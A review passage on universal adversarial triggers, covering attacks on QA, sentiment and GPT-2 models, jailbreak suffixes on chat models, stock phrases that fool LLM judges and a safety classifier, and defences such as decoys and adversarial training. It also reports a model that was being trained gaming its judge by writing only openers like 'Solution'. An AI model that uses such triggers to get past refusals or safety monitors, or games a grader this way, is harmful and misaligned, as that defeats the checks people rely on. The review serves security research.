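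Wallace and colleagues also tested the triggers on questions cut to their first word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?". Sugawara and colleagues had already shown that SQuAD models often give the same answer to questions shortened this way. The triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". BiDAF was evidently selecting a span of the right type in a suitable setting, and the trigger offered an ideal one. The rest of the question was the model's main protection, and it wasn't enough in nearly half the cases.

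Word order mattered much more for some triggers than for others. Wallace and colleagues tested this with triggers optimised on two copies of BiDAF at once. Shuffling the words surrounding the answer reduced the "why" trigger's success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%, probably because "because" no longer stood just before the answer. The "who" trigger, which repeats "who" three times after the name, fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%. Moving the triggers to the end of the paragraph raised the success rate of "why" to 37.4% but lowered those of "who" and "when" to about 14%.

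### Text generation: steering GPT-2

For the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the search found a trigger of six sub-word tokens that look like scraps of unrelated words and end in "Blacks". Wallace and colleagues generated 100 texts from this trigger, labelled them by hand, and classed 63% as explicitly racist. With "Blacks" alone as the prompt, only 2% were, so the racist output depended mostly on the apparent gibberish before that word. The outputs included hateful first-person rants, threats of violence, sexual remarks, and invented news reports and quotations from politicians. When the researchers replaced the last word with the name of another group, GPT-2 still produced egregious texts.

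The count is not fully reliable. Each text was supposed to get one of four labels, but the shares in the appendix (63% racist, 20% about race without being explicitly racist, 25% offensive in other ways and 2% harmless) add up to 110%. The harmless share matches the main text, which says 98% of outputs were racial or offensive, so the error must lie in the other three. The true figure for explicit racism could be as low as 53%. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that such labels are highly subjective, but no plausible correction would bring the explicitly racist share down to 2%.

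A larger reservation is that the evidence for universality is weaker for GPT-2 than for the other three tasks. Wallace and colleagues generated all 100 texts from the trigger alone, with no user's text after it, so they measured how well one prompt works. Their claim that GPT-2 turns racist whatever the user writes rests on a few printed examples and an invitation to try the online demo. For the other tasks, they tested a single trigger on hundreds or thousands of inputs.

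#### Other topics

In *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star* (2021), Heidenreich and Williams repeated the GPT-2 attack with four other topics: vaccine safety, climate change, the PizzaGate conspiracy theory and the shape of the Earth. For each topic, they wrote target sentences on both sides and ran the search with supporting, opposing and mixed sets of these sentences. They produced 50 triggers per set and sampled 20 texts from each trigger, again without any user text.

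Triggers worked best on the broad topics: the average trigger kept GPT-2 on topic in 83% to 88% of texts for vaccines and 73% to 86% for climate, depending on the target set, and the best triggers did so every time. The averages were much lower for PizzaGate (17% to 50%) and flat Earth (6% to 19%), though the best trigger for each target set kept at least half of the texts on topic. Heidenreich and Williams did not compare these triggers with a plain prompt that names the topic. Of the two successful flat-Earth triggers they print, one contains the word "earth" and the other the word "Flat", so some of the success may come from naming the topic.

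Controlling the stance was harder. Texts about climate change tended to accept that humans are causing it, and texts about vaccines tended to oppose them. Target sentences that argued the other way at most weakened these tendencies. On the two fringe topics, the stance followed the targets somewhat, but few of the texts were on topic. Heidenreich and Williams left open why such triggers exist.

#### A trigger as a summary of its targets

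Subhash and colleagues suggest that a trigger works by acting like an embedding of the text the attacker wants. In their account, the tokens mean nothing to a person, but the model represents them much as it represents the target sentences, so it continues with similar text. This would also explain why longer triggers work better, since they have more room to capture the meaning of the targets.

They first varied the words of the 2019 trigger, apparently on a later model, OPT-350M. Removing words from the left made racist output rarer, and the last word alone produced none. Of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words, 6 gave coherent racist text, and 5 of those 6 orders ended in "Blacks". When they replaced the last word with the name of another racial group, the abuse targeted that group instead. When they replaced it with each of 100 random English words, only 5 gave problematic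 text. The effect depends on both a meaningful last word and the fragments before it.

The main evidence is a comparison of representations inside GPT-2. For each of ten groups of sentences, Subhash and colleagues took the vectors from the model's final layer, which have 768 numbers per token, and averaged them over each sentence. They then used UMAP, a method that shortens vectors while trying to keep similar ones close together. The trigger and its variants were close to the racist target sentences and to other racist sentences not used in the search. They were further from positive sentences about the same racial groups, which suggests that the closeness isn't due only to the shared word "Blacks". The pattern held across many settings, including compression to as many as 250 dimensions.

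Triggers meant to produce flat-Earth and anti-vaccination text were also close to their targets, but they were close to sentences arguing the opposite too, and the texts they produced sometimes took the opposite side. This fits Heidenreich and Williams's finding that a trigger can capture a topic without capturing a point of view.

The account is still a hypothesis. Subhash and colleagues warn that compression may give an incomplete picture and that they rearranged only one trigger. Style could also explain some of the clustering, because ChatGPT wrote most of the comparison sentences and people wrote the target sentences. Nor does the clustering show that closeness in this space causes the output. To show that, someone would have to move the trigger's representation away from the racist region and check whether the racist text stops.

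## Whether triggers work on other models, and whether they can be stopped

Triggers are much more dangerous if they transfer, meaning they work on models nobody optimised them for, because companies that sell access to closed models don't give out gradients. Image perturbations had transferred between networks to varying degrees. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their triggers transferred on every task they considered, and their main paper gives figures for inference, question answering and text generation.

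### Transfer in 2019

The inference triggers transferred almost perfectly. Wallace and colleagues searched for them using two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), and then tested them on a second DA model that used ELMo's embeddings. The word "nobody" cut that model's accuracy on entailment examples from 90.88% to 0.50%. The five most effective words lowered it by an average of 90 points, slightly more than for the other two models. The ELMo-based model also lost the most on contradictions (19 points), but on neutral examples it lost 64 points while ESIM lost 81.

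All three models were trained on SNLI, though, and had probably learned the same dataset artifacts, so this was an easy test of transfer. Wallace and colleagues left the search for triggers that transfer across datasets to future research.

Song and colleagues later tested whether sentiment triggers work on other models. They trained one LSTM on short SST reviews and another on reviews from the film site IMDB, then tried each model's triggers on the other. Accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points, depending on the direction of transfer and the label. Triggers also carried over between an LSTM and a BERT-based classifier, but unevenly. Those made on the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

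Triggers transferred less consistently in question answering. Wallace and colleagues tried their BiDAF triggers on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that reads words character by character. They also made triggers on two copies of BiDAF at once, hoping that these would depend less on the quirks of one model. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model selected exactly the attacker's answer. For "why" questions, the one-copy and two-copy searches returned the same trigger.

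| Question type | Trigger made on | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo variant | Character variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | one or two copies | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | one copy | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| Who | two copies | 34.4 | 28.9 | 7.3 | 33.5 |
| When | one copy | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| When | two copies | 39.4 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 18.4 |
| Where | one copy | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
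| Where | two copies | 42.9 | 14.4 | 30.7 | 8.4 |

Triggers made on one copy of BiDAF had success rates from 4.2% to 49.7% on the three new models. Adding a second copy raised the success rate on these models in seven of the nine cases where it changed the trigger, most of all for "where" questions on the ELMo variant, and lowered it in the other two. The changed triggers were always less successful on the original BiDAF.

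The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, that triggers cause 72% of "why" questions to be answered "to kill american people". That figure comes from a shortened trigger. Wallace and colleagues deleted tokens from the "why" trigger one at a time, querying the ELMo variant as they went, and kept the version that worked best on it. This version, which dropped two punctuation marks and the word "known", succeeded on 72.9% of questions. It is a real attack that needs no gradients from the ELMo variant, but its success rate doesn't measure how well a trigger transfers to an unseen model, because the ELMo variant was used to choose it. The unaltered trigger succeeded on 49.7%. Shortening also raised the success of "where" triggers on the ELMo variant to 51.3%, but "who" triggers reached only 9.47%. On the original BiDAF, every deletion made the triggers weaker, so some of their tokens were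 useful only against the model they came from.

The trigger that made GPT-2 produce racist text also worked on a larger version with 345 million parameters. Wallace and colleagues found the larger model's outputs more fluent and classed 58% of them as explicitly racist, compared with 63% for the smaller model. These are two sizes of one model, so the result is weak evidence about unrelated text generators, although Subhash and colleagues later got racist text from OPT-350M with the same trigger.

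### Chat models

By 2023, developers were training chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers wanted triggers that would stop the refusals. Zou and colleagues found such triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which descends from the 2019 search, and reported that triggers made on open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this to mean that one string could make almost any chat model comply with harmful requests.

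Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They made three triggers on each of the model combinations that Zou and colleagues had found most effective. They then measured how much adding a trigger raised the share of harmful answers, so as not to count answers the model would have given anyway. The triggers transferred to some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, and failed on others. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average rise was zero.

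Developers had trained all three of these models by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Such models were hard to attack even directly. Three triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. Triggers didn't transfer even between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, in either direction.

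Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers were much easier to attack. The search needed fewer steps on these models, and the triggers it found produced harmful answers more often. Most of these triggers also worked on unsafe requests from five collections that the search hadn't used. Some of the models had looked safe in ordinary tests, where one that Meade and colleagues had trained on Llama2-7B-Chat's answers responded harmfully to just 0.2% of unsafe requests.

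"Universal" in the title of Meade and colleagues' paper has a different meaning than it did in 2019. Wallace and colleagues meant that one trigger works on many inputs, and Meade and colleagues confirmed this for the weaker models. They refuted the stronger idea that one trigger works on many models, although they did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5. They saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't claim that a widely transferable trigger is impossible, only that Greedy Coordinate Gradient doesn't reliably find one.

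### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that separate triggers that transfer from those that don't. For each of four small or mid-sized chat models, they made 10,000 suffixes (triggers placed at the end), 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

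Their explanation relies on a refusal direction inside the model. To find it, they averaged the model's internal vectors over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests and that removing it suppresses refusals. If $r$ is the refusal direction, $a_p$ the internal vector for a request and $a_{p+s}$ the vector for the same request with the suffix, the "push" of the suffix is

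$$\text{push} = \langle a_p, r\rangle - \langle a_{p+s}, r\rangle$$

Push is how far the suffix moves a request away from where refusals happen. In a regression on three properties of the request and the suffix, push was the strongest predictor of success for three of the four models. For Vicuna, the request's initial closeness to the refusal direction was a stronger predictor. With the other two properties at their average values, a one-standard-deviation rise in push multiplied the odds of success by 20 to 40 on Qwen 2.5, Vicuna and Llama 2, and by about 3 on Llama 3.2. The third property, how far the suffix moved the request in other directions, had smaller effects, raising the odds on some models and lowering them on others.

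Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained surprisingly little of the variation in success, less than 5% on every model.

A suffix's push away from refusal depends on the model and cannot be determined from the suffix's text. A suffix that stops refusals would also be expected to move the model away from refusing, so measuring push comes close to restating the outcome. The finding is therefore better at describing how successful suffixes work than at predicting which string will break a new model. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder model to attack, often worked on Qwen, but suffixes made on Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2.

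### Fixed phrases on reasoning models and judges

Some fixed phrases that cause errors can be found without gradient search. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added stock sentences to maths problems given to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They found the sentences by attacking DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and then tried them on DeepSeek R1, a related reasoning model. The three sentences were a remark about saving 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer might be around 175.

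R1's reported error rate tripled, from 1.5% to 4.5%, but the higher figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. If errors came independently at 1.5% per attempt, three attempts with no trigger would produce at least one error on about 4.4% of problems. The results for single sentences are a fairer guide. The question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, the remark about savings multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat fact left it unchanged. With 225 problems, even the doubling reflects only a handful of errors, and the question about 175 isn't really irrelevant, because it hints at a wrong answer.

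Longer answers were a more common effect. With a trigger, OpenAI's o1 wrote answers more than 1.5 times the original length in 26.4% of cases, and o3-mini in 16.8%, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Irrelevant material seems to do more harm when it fits the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) added several kinds of distracting detail to maths problems, such as quantities that belong to someone else in the story, and found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. Those details varied from problem to problem, so they aren't triggers in the 2019 sense.

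Fixed phrases have caused worse trouble for models that grade other models' answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem by accident while training a model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution", because the judge kept marking them correct.

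Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty answers, including a blank space, a colon and "Thought process:", to various judges. The table shows how often the judges accepted them on one benchmark of questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten phrases (%) | Most effective phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
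| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

The newest judges tested nearly always rejected the empty answers on this benchmark, but on a second one o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced o1 and Claude 4 with stronger models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that emojis can also sway judges, and that positive ones can make a judge more likely to call a text harmless.

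A model that resists ready-made phrases may still be vulnerable to ones found by a search. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers fixed questions about a document with probabilities instead of text. Businesses use it to sort content and run safety checks. Common tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. Liu and colleagues then searched for one suffix per dataset, using ten documents and only the probabilities that Jev returned. Those suffixes changed Jev's answers on 43% of documents not used in the search, while a neutral note of the same kind changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on some datasets to 67% on patents. On one set of records of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, a suffix made Jev pass 30% of them as safe.

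The suffixes never named the subject of the question, so a document's correct label stayed the same. One suffix, found with a question about computer science papers, flipped the classification of 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets with different questions, such as whether a news story was about sport. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues had suggested looking for triggers that work across tasks. Such triggers are possible in a model that does many tasks because the same network handles them all. Jev is a specialised product, so we can infer little from its weakness about the leading chat models, but it shows that a late-2026 system was still vulnerable to the 2019 attack.

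### Can a filter or a reader spot a trigger?

The simplest defence is to look for rare words. Song and colleagues calculated that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear in the SST training data 14 times on average, compared with 6,700 times for the words in normal reviews. A filter based on word frequency would catch that trigger, along with some genuine reviews that mention unusual names. It would miss "nobody", which is common in SNLI and was the best inference trigger.

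Song and colleagues also showed that sentiment triggers can look less strange. They searched over the inputs of a text generator instead of over individual words, so that every candidate was a phrase the generator might plausibly write. One result was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". They then collected five judgements of each text from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers called 44% of texts with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% for the older kind and 83% for real text. About half of the judgements still called the new triggers unnatural. Two online grammar checkers found only slightly fewer errors in the new triggers than in the older ones.

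The natural triggers were more fluent but somewhat weaker than those from the older search. With eight words, they cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%, while the older search cut it to 15.5%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell to 8.6% with the natural triggers and 2.9% with the older search. The gap was smaller for inference, where the natural triggers were more predictable to GPT-2 than the real hypotheses, so a filter that rejects improbable text would not have caught them. But a phrase such as "the man drowned in hospital and died in" adds new claims to a hypothesis and may well change the correct label.

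This problem is much worse for the fluent triggers of Arockiaraj and colleagues. They kept only candidates that fitted common part-of-speech patterns, and penalised sequences to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their search returned "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%, and phrases like "wondrously radiant vitality", which cut accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%. These phrases are grammatical, but like "sucks lifeless lifeless" they state the sentiment that the attacker wants the model to predict, so probably not every such prediction is an error. Song and colleagues barred sentiment words, so their triggers are better evidence that a trigger can be both natural and misleading.

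Long texts also help to hide a trigger. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, added three tokens to the end of news articles and cut a fake-news detector's accuracy to 5% on real stories and 16% on fake ones. When 78 people rated the articles' readability out of ten, the trigger lowered the average for 500-word articles only from 7.4 to 7.0. The readers weren't asked to look for tampering, and might have found it if they had been.

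### Decoy triggers

Le and colleagues built a defence, DARCY, that exploits the search instead of examining the wording. A search for triggers looks for whatever lowers the loss most, so a defender can plant an easy answer and wait for attackers to find it. For a sentiment model, this works as follows:

1. Choose decoy words for each label, for example "queen gambit" for positive.
2. Add the decoy to some of the negative training reviews and label those copies positive.
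3. Train the model on the copies together with the normal data, so that the decoy becomes a very strong trigger.
4. Train a second, smaller network to recognise the pattern that decoys produce in the model's last layer, and flag any input that shows it.

DARCY's detector reads the model's internal pattern because the attacker's search may find a word close to the decoy instead of the decoy itself. Against the ordinary 2019 attack, DARCY detected up to 99% of triggers, and in most cases it falsely flagged under 2% of clean texts. Accuracy on clean texts stayed within about one percentage point of the undefended model's.

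A single decoy was weak against attackers who changed their search. Le and colleagues simulated an attacker who skips the 20 most promising candidates at each step, because decoys are likely to be among them. With one decoy per label, DARCY then detected 50.4% of triggers against a recurrent network trained on film reviews. On a BERT model trained on SST, it detected 1.6%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Five decoys raised these figures to 87.6% and 89.4%. Another simulated attacker knew about the decoys and built a copy of the detector to avoid them. Detection then fell close to zero with one decoy but was over 98% with ten or more.

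A simpler defence sometimes did as well as DARCY. The defender runs the trigger search on their own model several times and trains a detector on the results. On film reviews with BERT, this caught 95.2% of triggers from the attacker who skips candidates, compared with 85.3% for DARCY with five decoys, though it did much worse on some other datasets. DARCY's detection rate also fell sharply, however many decoys it used, when the attacker could see the detector and include it in the search. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (Peng, He and colleagues, 2024) later described an attack that evaded DARCY.

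### Training on triggers

Adversarial training is meant to make a model resist triggers rather than detect them. Arockiaraj and colleagues searched for triggers on their sentiment model, added them to correctly labeled training reviews, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle 100 times. Their abstract reports that accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but their detailed results show a rise from 3.0% to 48.8%. Accuracy on clean reviews barely changed, at 83.9%. The best version was trained only on reviews with triggers. Two versions that were also trained on the original reviews reached only 32.9% under attack.

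This is a large improvement, but the model still misclassifies more than half of the attacked reviews, which is slightly worse than random guessing. The test used a single small dataset and covered only attacks meant to make negative reviews look positive.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with judges. They took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labelled these as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. They did not add the ten empty answers used in the test. On the benchmark where Qwen2.5-72B had accepted 51.4% of empty answers, the smaller of two retrained judges accepted almost none, and its agreement with human graders remained high. The larger one still accepted up to about 5% on a second benchmark. Ten stock phrases are easier to resist than triggers found by a fresh search against the retrained judge, and the results on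 Jev show how large that difference can be.
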